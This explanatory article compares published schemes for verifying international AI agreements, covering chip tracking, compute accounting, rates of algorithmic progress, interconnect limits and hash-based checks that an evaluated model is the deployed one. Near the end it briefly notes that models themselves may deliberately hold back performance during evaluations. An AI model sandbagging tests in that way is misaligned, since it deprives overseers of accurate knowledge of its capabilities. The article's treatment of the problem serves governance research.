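# Published taxonomies of verification targets for international AI agreements compared

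## What a verification target is

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement follows its rules, usually by trying to detect violations. A verification target is whatever the checker examines, such as a building full of computer chips or a claim about what those chips computed last month. The choice of target is less obvious for AI than for nuclear material, which inspectors can count and weigh, because much of AI is software that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Since 2023, researchers have published several quite different schemes for dividing AI development into parts a rival state could check.

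### Why rivals want to check before they agree

States have reasons to limit advanced AI together, because the systems might help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or people might lose control of them. But no state has much reason to go first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, imagine a system that makes such weapons easier to obtain unless its developer builds it securely. If only one state takes this precaution, it weakens its own AI industry and still faces the danger from everyone else's systems. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concludes that limits make sense for either the U.S. or China only when it can be fairly sure the other has accepted them too.

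If that is right, the prospects of a treaty depend partly on whether anyone can check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiability" for how far states can tell whether the others comply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and research. They made verification a key part of it because the parties would not trust each other.

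Nuclear negotiators also had trouble agreeing on verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963, the number of on-site inspections each side would accept per year summed up the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive test ban. States sometimes sign treaties without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it, which is roughly the outcome AI negotiators fear.

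The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists uses of verification besides catching violators, including deterrence and giving an honest party the chance to show that it complies.

### Prover, verifier and declaration

In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party that has to show it complies, and the verifier is the party that checks. The prover could be a company, or a government that constrains the companies on its territory. The verifier could be a government body or a third party. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states.

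A declaration is a party's own report of what it owns or has done, which the verifier tests. In the regime that Baker and colleagues describe, AI companies and cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power) would declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they used them for. The report on use is far more sensitive because it covers training data, code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They would therefore submit it through secure hardware on which the verifier can run agreed tests and learn little beyond pass or fail. Reporting where the chips are is less dangerous. Even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

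The verifier then has to check whether the declaration is correct (true) and complete (the prover left out nothing it had to report). Completeness is usually harder to check, because the prover doesn't list what it left out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that gives some idea of the scale of the problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million whose ownership is less certain. A correct and complete declaration can still describe a violation. For example, a company might truthfully report training data that contains banned biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.

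### From the chip factory to the user

AI development starts with chip manufacture, which leaves records at a small number of firms. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest circuits, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think a verifier could track chips from a few known sites. Data centers, the buildings where the chips run, draw power around the clock and give it off as heat. A center with the equivalent of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can pick out. One with the equivalent of 100 fits into a 12-meter container and has no distinctive appearance.

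After that, the traces are mostly digital. Training data and code are stored in files and appear in the records of the jobs that used them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors log and review the data. The training run, in which chips adjust the model's weights over weeks or months, uses chip-hours and electricity, sends data between chips and produces intermediate versions of the model. The finished weights are a file, and a copy is identical to the original. Evaluation, which tests what a model can do and tends to do, produces scores that a verifier can try to reproduce with the same weights. Deployment, when people start using the model, leaves usage logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record the chip-hours, the model, the customer's account key and the tokens (the word fragments that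 models read and write) for each deployment job.

This order is only approximate. Developers test models during training, and the log that Dean and Larsen propose has a column for whether customers' conversations are used in training.

An outsider can partly observe the factories and data centers without the prover's help, but the later stages happen inside machines that the prover controls. Testing a company's public product would miss whatever the company runs in private. Many authors therefore approach the later stages through compute, the computing power that all these stages need. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for other resources instead, but electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. Daley's article in War on the Rocks explains how physical evidence can lead to digital evidence. Once a verifier has identified a data center,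 an agreement could compel its operator to produce logs of how it was used.

The weak point of this approach is that it doesn't cover small computing jobs. Baker and colleagues limit their regime to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when it runs at a smaller scale.

### Objects, claims and methods

A verification target is either an object or a claim. An object is something a verifier can point to, such as a data center. A claim is a statement about an object that could turn out to be false, such as "this center ran no undeclared training." A method, such as an inspection, is a way of finding out whether a claim is true, and is not itself a target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a method, in that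 it is a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules. Many published schemes list methods rather than targets.

Suppose inspectors visit a declared data center with the owner's inventory and count the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of what could be verified covers this visit under "compute capacities," a heading that names an object and one of its properties and includes the total number of AI chips in use. Baker and colleagues would file the visit under the claim that the prover has no hidden clusters, since chips still in their racks have not been moved to a secret site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies it by method, as "physical inspection and on-site auditing," which also covers visits to chip factories and storage sites. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026)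 is based on a list of nuclear inspectors' tools and has an entry for the inventory itself.

The taxonomies can't be matched category by category, because methods and claims don't correspond one to one. A whistleblower program can support almost any claim, while verifying that no hidden data center exists may require satellites, chip records and informants together. A taxonomy with more categories isn't necessarily more thorough, since it may only split one method into several. Koopmanschap and Barten list on-site inspectors, challenge inspections and chip factory inspections as three separate policies, and they place the factory inspections under a different problem from the other two.

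Some papers combine these kinds of target. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) groups its methods by whether they would establish where a chip is, who has it or what they use it for. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns policy goals into checkable claims, then discusses ways to verify them.

Stating verification targets as claims makes it easier to see what a tool leaves unverified. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording the data entering and leaving a cluster, lists the claims it helps to verify and those it does not address, including those about hidden computing resources.

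Claims also differ a lot in how much checking they need. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, gives the example of a claim that a company is serving a particular model that has passed certain evaluations. A verifier can test that by examining the model and the chips that serve it. To show that the company trained nothing else anywhere, the verifier would have to account for all of the company's large-scale computing, including any it never declared.

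### Two meanings of "layer"

Writers on AI verification use "layer" in two ways that are easy to confuse. A target layer is a part of AI development that a verifier can check, such as chips, data centers or deployment. An evidence layer, which Baker and colleagues call a "verification layer", is a set of similar methods, with one for every claim in their framework, that could check compliance from end to end on its own. They count six such layers, which draw on security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips, and people.

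The difference matters when something fails. Suppose a verifier watches six target layers and has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation in each. A prover who wants to cheat needs only one way through and will pick the easiest, so the chance of detection is the smallest of the six:

P(detection) = min(p₁, …, p₆) = 50 percent

If the verifier loses sight of one layer completely, the result drops to zero. Now suppose six evidence layers, each with a 50 percent chance of exposing any given violation and each independent of the rest. The prover has to get past all of them:

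P(detection) = 1 − (1 − 0.5)⁶ ≈ 98 percent

Here the loss of a whole layer lowers the figure only to about 97 percent.

The numbers are invented, and both formulas make verification look somewhat more reliable than it is. The first doesn't account for a prover who commits a small violation in each of several places, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge. The second assumes that the layers are independent, but Baker and colleagues describe theirs only as "largely independent." For example, a small, loyal team that lies well could defeat two of the six layers, whistleblower programs and personnel interviews, at once.

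Amodo and Krawec speak of layering more loosely. Amodo means that technical tools should work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Krawec means the IAEA's practice of comparing what a state reports with what inspectors and open sources show. Both are closer to evidence layers than to target layers, though neither requires each body of evidence to be sufficient on its own.

### The schemes compared

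The schemes compared here date from 2023 or later. Some are designed for agreements between states, and others could serve as a building block for one. The second group includes methods for enforcing chip export controls and the audited reports on companies' use of compute that Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers crucial to nearly all proposals for slowing AI development. The main precursor, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), sets out mechanisms that would let outsiders check developers' claims about their AI systems. Verifying compliance with a rule does not establish that the rule is a good one. A verifier might confirm that a model stayed under a training limit, and the model might still be dangerous.

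- March 2023: Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, on rules for large training runs.
- April 2023: Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, on nuclear precedents.
- August 2024: Wasil and colleagues, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, a catalogue of methods.
- November 2024: Scher and Thiergart, on mechanisms for three policy goals.
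- June 2025: the UN Scientific Advisory Board, with one list of things to verify and another of methods.
- July 2025: Baker and colleagues, on four claims and six evidence layers.
- July 2025: Harack and colleagues, on several possible agreements and ways to verify them.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues, a draft agreement that relies on control of chips.
- April 2026: *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, on the feasibility of hardware-level mechanisms.
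- June 2026: *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, on limits to research itself.
- June 2026: *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, on a cluster's data traffic.
- July 2026: Koopmanschap and Barten, on three problems in controlling chips.
- July 2026: Krawec, on 24 IAEA tools and their possible AI counterparts.
- September 2026: *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, on the location, users and uses of exported chips.
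- November 10, 2026: Lifland, on audited reports of how companies use compute.
- November 17, 2026: Dean and Larsen, on how to log, classify and audit that use.
- November 24, 2026: Shih and colleagues, on three approaches to verification between the United States and China.

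## Schemes that divide AI development by its inputs

One way to choose verification targets is to list the inputs a developer needs to build a frontier model, then ask which of them an outsider could track. Developers need chips, data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and cooling. A verifier who can measure an essential input learns something about every activity that depends on it.

Most authors who divide AI development by its inputs choose compute as the verification target. The case for compute is strong for today's largest training runs but weakens as algorithms improve, and researchers disagree widely about how fast they are improving.

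### Specialization and physical footprint

Baker and colleagues compare six inputs in an appendix, rating each on how specialized it is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up.

| Input | Specialized to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end AI chips) | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Data (training datasets) | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
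| Human capital (frontier researchers and engineers) | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies |

Both properties affect how much a verifier must inspect things unrelated to the agreement. If an input has many uses, the verifier must check the innocent ones to rule them out. Accounting for all of a region's electricity, for example, would mean asking about its steelworks and hospitals. If an input has a small footprint, the verifier must search more places. An undeclared dataset could sit on almost any storage drive, so a thorough search would have to go almost everywhere, whereas thousands of chips could only be in buildings with plenty of power and cooling.

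Algorithms match compute on specialization, since the leading companies increasingly have proprietary algorithms that they use mainly at large scale, but they have little physical footprint because an algorithm fits in a file. Electricity matches compute on footprint. A large AI data center often has its own substation, and some have a power plant next door, which makes the supply easier to attribute. But an operator could spread the chips over many sites, and a power plant's output is hard to trace to all its customers. Water does worst because, although evaporative cooling uses roughly 1,800 to 2,900 liters per megawatt-hour, an operator can switch to chillers, which use electricity instead.

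These ratings are judgments, and the one for compute holds only at large scale. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same raw computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100s. A rule that applied to tens of AI chips would therefore have to cover ordinary consumer hardware, and compute would lose much of its advantage over the other inputs. This is one reason they limit their regime to thousands of chips.

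### Compute as the unit of account

Compute also suits accounting because a developer can use each chip-hour only once. A declared data center with 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator's declared jobs add up to 6.5 million, it must explain the other 700,000, perhaps as idle time or repairs. Data and algorithms give the verifier no such total. A developer can reuse a dataset for a secret run without taking anything away from the first run. The subgoals and evidence layers of Baker and colleagues all serve to check this kind of account.

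The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five arguments for compute. The first is that frontier AI needs it: the amount that developers use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The other four concern feasibility, and they appeared earlier in the work of Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*:

- Compute is detectable, because large-scale development needs large clusters in data centers.
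- It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold a chip from someone. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, in units such as operations per second or bytes of memory.
- It is concentrated, because few companies make advanced chips or have enough of them to develop frontier AI.

Excludability lets an agreement link verification to enforcement, but the Board concedes that it also makes compute contested, since some countries already restrict exports of key hardware. Quantifiability also has limits, because a rule has to pick the numbers that matter and manufacturers can then design around them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A800 chip, which complied with the U.S. export rules of October 2022 but could still handle complex AI tasks. It sold very well in China until the U.S.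 tightened the rules a year later.

None of the five arguments shows that a verifier can tell what the chips computed. The Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that operators could fit to existing hardware. Tamper detection can make the readings trustworthy, but it can't confirm the content of the computation. Compute is therefore a good verification target for claims about how much of it was used, but further evidence is needed to verify claims about models.

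The Board groups the ways of getting that evidence into four families. Institutional mechanisms are audits by people, which require some access and trust. Software mechanisms create records that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography. Hardware mechanisms use the chips, or devices attached to them, to attest to what developers do. Whistleblower protections let employees confirm or dispute what their employer says.

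Some families are much closer to ready than others. Experts' estimates for developing hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility." The Board expects verification to begin with cryptographic records and self-reporting. In one version, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would check for that notice before granting access to the chips.

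### Targets crossed with capacities

The Board lists mechanisms and things to verify but doesn't match them to each other. Reuel and colleagues come closer with a grid whose columns are four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Its rows are "capacities", the things that people governing AI need to be able to do. The grid treats assessment, access, verification and security separately for each target. Two more capacities, turning policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the AI ecosystem, span all four targets.

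Reuel and colleagues define verification narrowly. Testing a developer's claim about what data went into a model counts as verification, while finding out what data was used counts as assessment. They list open verification problems for each target.

| Target | Open verification problems | Some of the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Showing which data a developer did or did not use to train a model; checking compliance with data licenses | A leading protocol can miss small amounts of harmful data, and the prover must disclose its data, weights and code |
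| Compute | Showing where a chip is; showing what jobs it ran | Satellite positioning signals can be faked; secure hardware may slow large jobs too much |
| Models and algorithms | Showing that a model has the claimed properties; keeping track of updates; showing that a developer really did the training | Mathematical proofs about a model's behavior become too complex for the largest models; a cheat can forge some proofs of training cheaply |
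| Deployment | Showing that users get the model that auditors examined; identifying AI-generated content | Cryptographic proofs need too much computing for large models; watermarks are weak in text |

The scheme includes data licenses and watermarks, which are mostly matters for domestic regulation rather than a treaty. It also isn't purely a list of inputs, since it includes deployment, which is something developers do with a finished model. It doesn't include electricity, water or staff as targets.

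The data column shows why inspecting an input is often not enough. Even if a verifier confirms that a dataset contains nothing prohibited, the developer may have trained on a different one. To rule that out, the verifier has to link the dataset to the model. One way to do this uses a record of the training run and a computing cluster that both sides trust, so verifying compliance with a rule about data can depend on access to computation.

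Reuel and colleagues don't rank compute above the other targets. They call compute governance a blunt instrument because past restrictions have covered a broad range of high-end chips, including many with harmless uses.

### The falling cost of a capability

Limits on compute in an agreement are usually meant to limit what AI systems can do. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the systems with that capability each year. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

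Better algorithms and better chips undermine different rules. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a training run needs, so a dangerous run can slip below a FLOP threshold. Better chips don't change that number, but they let a developer do the same work with fewer devices and less money, so more actors can afford the run and it is easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 per year, which is slower than most estimates for algorithms.

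Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate for algorithms. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its algorithms and data, b:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k is the amount by which capability increases with extra compute. Its estimated value is 0.168, based on three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training recipe stayed fixed while the compute varied. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

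Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10,000 H100s running for several months on the day an agreement takes effect, and that the agreement covers only clusters of 1,000 or more. At the rate that Ho and colleagues found, the number of H100s needed for a run of the same length after t years is:

N(t) = 10,000 / 6ᵗ

That gives about 1,670 chips after one year, 280 after two and 46 after three. The run falls outside the agreement's scope after 15 months. Satellites could detect the original cluster, but not a cluster of 46 chips.

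The answer depends heavily on the rate. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times per year, which is wide mainly because the three Llama families implied different values of k. Scher and Thiergart use an older estimate of 3, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several others between about 2.5 and 3.2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It reports 16 to 60 for recent models, but its overall expectation is 20, with an interval from 2 to 200.

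| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 1,000 H100s suffice | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 3 times | 25 months | 1,100 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months | 280 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 12 months | 100 |
| MIRI | 20 times | 9 months | 25 |

MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less compute, including through improvements made after the main phase of training. This is close to what treaty designers need to know, but the data are thin. The rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold per year. A critic in the comments on the full post considered the method unreliable and the result too high, in part because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Yet the same critic's forecast for one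 capability level implied that the compute needed would fall 13-fold in a year.

I̶t would take a rate near the bottom of these intervals to rescue a fixed threshold for long.

 Even at 2 times per year, the tenfold margin in the example would last only 40 months.

Small clusters may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some major innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might amount to a factor of only 20, compared with a common estimate of 22,000. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. The 2023 U.S. executive order set its threshold for reporting training runs at 10^26 FLOP, so treaty designers can take only limited reassurance from the finding.

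Epoch AI also suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. One source of such data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. This is a problem for schemes that count a single input, because developers can replace the chips the verifier counts with data, which is easy to copy.

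One remedy is to keep lowering the threshold, but Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Lowering the threshold would become intrusive well before then, since each reduction brings more ordinary hardware under inspection.

### Time to prepare defenses

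Baker and colleagues accept most of this objection. They doubt that verification could block a specific capability forever, and they expect that states will eventually need defenses against it. In their view, the purpose of verification is to monitor the frontier so that states understand the newest capabilities and can use them defensively before they spread. This is why their definition of large-scale compute moves with the frontier.

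The reply relies on the largest developers staying ahead, and Pilz and colleagues explain why they might. Greater efficiency lets more actors reach an existing capability (the "access effect"), but it also lets everyone do more with the same budget (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first. They are also increasing their budgets. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms. On those figures, a developer with a constant budget gains a factor of 4.5 each year, while one whose budget grows 2.5 times a year gains a factor of about 11.

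Whether the extra time is useful depends on the type of danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leading model could find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that in biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a superior model is little help to the defender.

The reply also works better for agreements that let the frontier advance under supervision than for those that cap training. Under a cap, nobody may legally build the larger model that would have given the warning. But algorithms can still improve, so a dangerous capability might first appear in a run that the rules allow.

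An agreement of that kind would have to slow the improvement itself. Baker and colleagues mention limits on making and acquiring chips, and perhaps on algorithmic experiments that need a lot of compute, but they call this option costly. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Because algorithms are easy to hide, he suggests tracking and interviewing the relatively few researchers who can advance the frontier. That would make human capital a verification target alongside compute, at least until AI systems can do the research themselves.

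## Schemes that start from a violation or a policy goal

A verifier can also start from what an agreement forbids and work out what would reveal a violation. The 1963 nuclear test ban talks are a simple example. A ban on all tests forbids one kind of event, an explosion, so the two sides could argue about how many inspections would reveal one. According to Daley, Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

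A dangerous AI project doesn't produce a single event like that, so someone has to decide what counts as a violation. In 2024, one research team started with two violations and collected methods for detecting them, while another started with three things a government might want to confirm about a rival's AI program.

### Two violations and ten methods

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect that verifiers would mainly need to detect unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. A training run could be unauthorized because it exceeds a FLOP limit, lacks a license, or uses data or algorithms the agreement prohibits. A data center could violate a limit on its computing capacity or networking. Detection should be reliable and come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

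The team compiled its methods from research on AI governance and arms control and from informal interviews with experts. It sorted them by whose cooperation they require. National technical means require little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods require that state to let inspectors in, and hardware-dependent methods require an agreement that includes the major chip manufacturers.

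| Group | Method | What it looks for | Violation it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat, seen from above | Data centers |
| | Whistleblowers | Reports from employees, contractors or local residents | Both |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use typical of large clusters | Both, but training runs only with finer measurements |
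| | Customs data analysis | Unexplained imports of chips and components | Data centers |
| | Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Mainly data centers |
| Access-dependent | Data center inspections | Chips, their identifiers and their activity logs | Both, but training runs probably only if the chips keep logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a plant makes, and whether they have required features | Data centers, indirectly |
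| | AI developer inspections | Code, training records and interviews with staff | Training runs |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Chips in undeclared places | Data centers |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, which the chip itself signals | Mainly training runs |

The total of ten depends on how finely one divides the methods. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wasil and colleagues list 12 by adding national intelligence services and splitting chip-based reporting in two.

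The last column is lopsided. Without the suspected state's cooperation, a verifier can look for data centers in several ways, but has only whistleblowers and perhaps electricity readings to tell it about training runs. Electricity readings are also hard to interpret. Take a center with 10,000 H100s that draws 10 megawatts, and suppose each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 30 days the center performs

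10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

That is roughly what it took to train the most powerful systems of 2024, but answering users' questions for a month could use a similar amount of electricity. The reading puts an upper limit on how much computing took place but provides little evidence of its purpose.

For most methods, the team gives a precedent from another field. For whistleblowers, it is a program that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs under a 2010 law, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions that result from their information. In one case, three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million. For chip-based reporting, the precedent is Nvidia graphics cards with built-in software that could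 detect when the owner was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

These precedents show that the methods can work, but neither involved a state with something to hide. Nvidia only had to deal with its own customers. The SEC could protect informants from a bank, but an AI researcher might have to inform on the government whose police would investigate the leak. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined adversary might keep its staff from contacting the verifier, and they suggest regular in-person interviews.

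Each group of methods also has more general weaknesses. National technical means are poor at detecting violations in software and violations that a state tries hard to conceal. Inspections require the suspected state's permission and put its trade secrets at risk. Hardware-dependent methods need more research, and they don't cover chips already in circulation unless someone retrofits or retires them. Wasil and colleagues therefore want to combine methods. For example, customs records might show more chips entering a region than its declared data centers need, and inspectors could then use a whistleblower's report to decide where to look.

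### Three policy goals

Scher and Thiergart, who work on technical governance at MIRI, organized their report around three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are authentic. The second goal builds on the first. If a verifier can account for nearly all AI chips and show that they are not being used for a large training run, it can be confident that no such run is happening in secret.

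They imagine an adversary state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They want verification and enforcement to make violations far more costly for such a state, for instance by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. They caution that an AI company may avoid a training method merely to save money, while a government might not care about the expense.

They describe many more methods than Wasil and colleagues do. Their full tables have 37 rows for the first goal, 34 for the second and 14 for the third, with estimates of how soon each method could be ready. The terms "low-tech" and "high-tech" come from their discussion of the first goal, but the other two involve a similar choice. A verifier can rely on people with a lot of access, or on devices that reveal less and mostly don't exist yet. Researchers disagree about how far access can replace the devices.

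### Locating the chips

The low-tech route uses measures that a verifier could begin to apply within about a year:

1. Each country reports which data centers house AI chips and enters the chips in a registry of owners and locations.
2. Inspectors visit those centers and check a random sample of chips against the registry, using each chip's unique identifier.
3. Between visits, cameras and monitored exits show whether anyone removes chips.
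4. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data center. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones.

Sampling makes the second step manageable. Suppose an operator has secretly moved 5 percent of its declared chips to another site. The chance that n randomly chosen chips are all in place is about 0.95ⁿ, so a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including a missing one. If only 1 percent are gone, inspectors need to sample about 300 for the same chance. Sampling works only for chips in the registry, and building the registry may be the hardest part. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use.

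In the high-tech route, the chips report their own location. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. Servers in known places send it a request and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Timings from several servers together narrow down the region. Delaying a reply can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

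The calculation assumes that the key exists only inside the chip. If someone copied it, another device could answer from somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that any existing AI chip would withstand a state with physical access to it. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop and over a year more to replace most of the existing stock.

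A quicker option is to put a secure processor next to each existing AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This is one version of a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). Development might take one to two years, and production and installation another year. But someone has to find the chips before fitting the enclosures, so for older hardware the high-tech route starts with much of the same work as the low-tech one.

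The main verification target is the chip, whether a scheme starts from a violation or a policy goal. Wasil and colleagues treat the data center itself as a possible violation, but Scher and Thiergart think one would be too easy to hide unless it were very large, perhaps with more than 50,000 AI chips. The world also has tens of thousands of data centers, and few of them are likely to house AI chips.

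### Ruling out a large training run

For the second goal, the verifier first sets aside hardware that couldn't support a large run, such as most ordinary processors and gaming cards. It might also set aside data centers with few AI chips, but cautiously, because several groups of about 5,000 chips might be able to train a model together.

The remaining chips could be used to break the rules, and the operator has to show that they aren't. The crudest way to show this is to unplug the data center. Inspectors could also read the code running on the chips, which needs no new technology but exposes some of the most sensitive information a country has.

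Scher and Thiergart find a third low-tech option especially promising. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights. A finished model that answers questions in text can run on a much smaller group of chips and send out little except the text. Operators could therefore wire the chips into pods of 128, for example, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors and cameras could check the networking equipment without anyone seeing the code.

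In a hypothetical example, a pod that produces 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each sends out 0.4 megabytes per second, well within a limit of 1 megabyte per second. The gradients for a model with 500 billion weights, at 2 bytes per weight, fill 1 terabyte. At the same limit, a single exchange of gradients would take over 11 days, and a large training run needs a great many exchanges. The limit might also block permitted work with images and video, and better methods of distributed training could make it ineffective.

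Power readings can help too, if inspectors first get temporary access to the code. The inspectors record power use and network traffic while the operator runs its usual approved workloads. Afterwards they monitor only these readings and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes. The initial access matters because an operator could otherwise disguise training as something else with an acceptable slowdown, perhaps 20 percent.

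In the high-tech route, the operator keeps a detailed log of every workload, including intermediate versions of the model and anything else needed to repeat the work. The verifier picks short segments and reruns them in a data center that both sides trust, which ideally reports only whether the results match. The operator then adds up the confirmed chip-hours and argues that too few remain for a violation. Building such a data center would be difficult, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the whole method is one to five years away. They expect it to take two to five years to develop FlexHEG devices that could compare a chip's memory with the log.

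The report also proposes chips that can run models but are very bad at training them. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, notes that the market for chips specialized for inference has grown since 2024. The chips on that market would probably be inefficient for the main phase of training, if they worked at all, but a determined state might use them anyway. To make inference chips useful for verification, designers would have to make training on them impractical on purpose.

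### Checking that an evaluation is genuine

The third goal is closer to what governments worry about than a compute limit is. The verifier has to know that the model it tests is the one the developer deploys, because a developer could submit a weaker one. The developer also wants to protect the model's weights, and the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret.

In the low-tech route, inspectors sit with the developer's staff and observe the tests, or both sides bring the model and the questions to a data center they trust. If the public can use the deployed model, evaluators can later repeat the tests on it and check whether it performs about as well. Intelligence services could also look for signs that a country is using far more capable systems than it submitted. Economic or military effects might reveal such systems, but their use in AI research or cyber operations would be harder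 to notice.

The high-tech route uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip computes a hash of the model's weights and code and signs it with its private key. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the files changes. The same procedure runs wherever the model is deployed, and an inspector compares the two hashes without seeing the files.

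Comparing hashes shows only whether two models are identical. Developers often keep modifying a model after outside testing, and even a harmless update changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-proof version histories, which could show that the deployed model differs only slightly from the tested one. They judged in 2024 that the basic technique was nearly solved in theory, but that existing chips might not be secure enough against attacks by states.

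Even a genuine result can be uninformative, because evaluators may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and developers or the models themselves may deliberately hold back performance. Scher and Thiergart expect that solving these problems will take much longer than securing the hardware. According to MIRI's update, AI capabilities in 2026 were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

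### A threshold in place of a safety case

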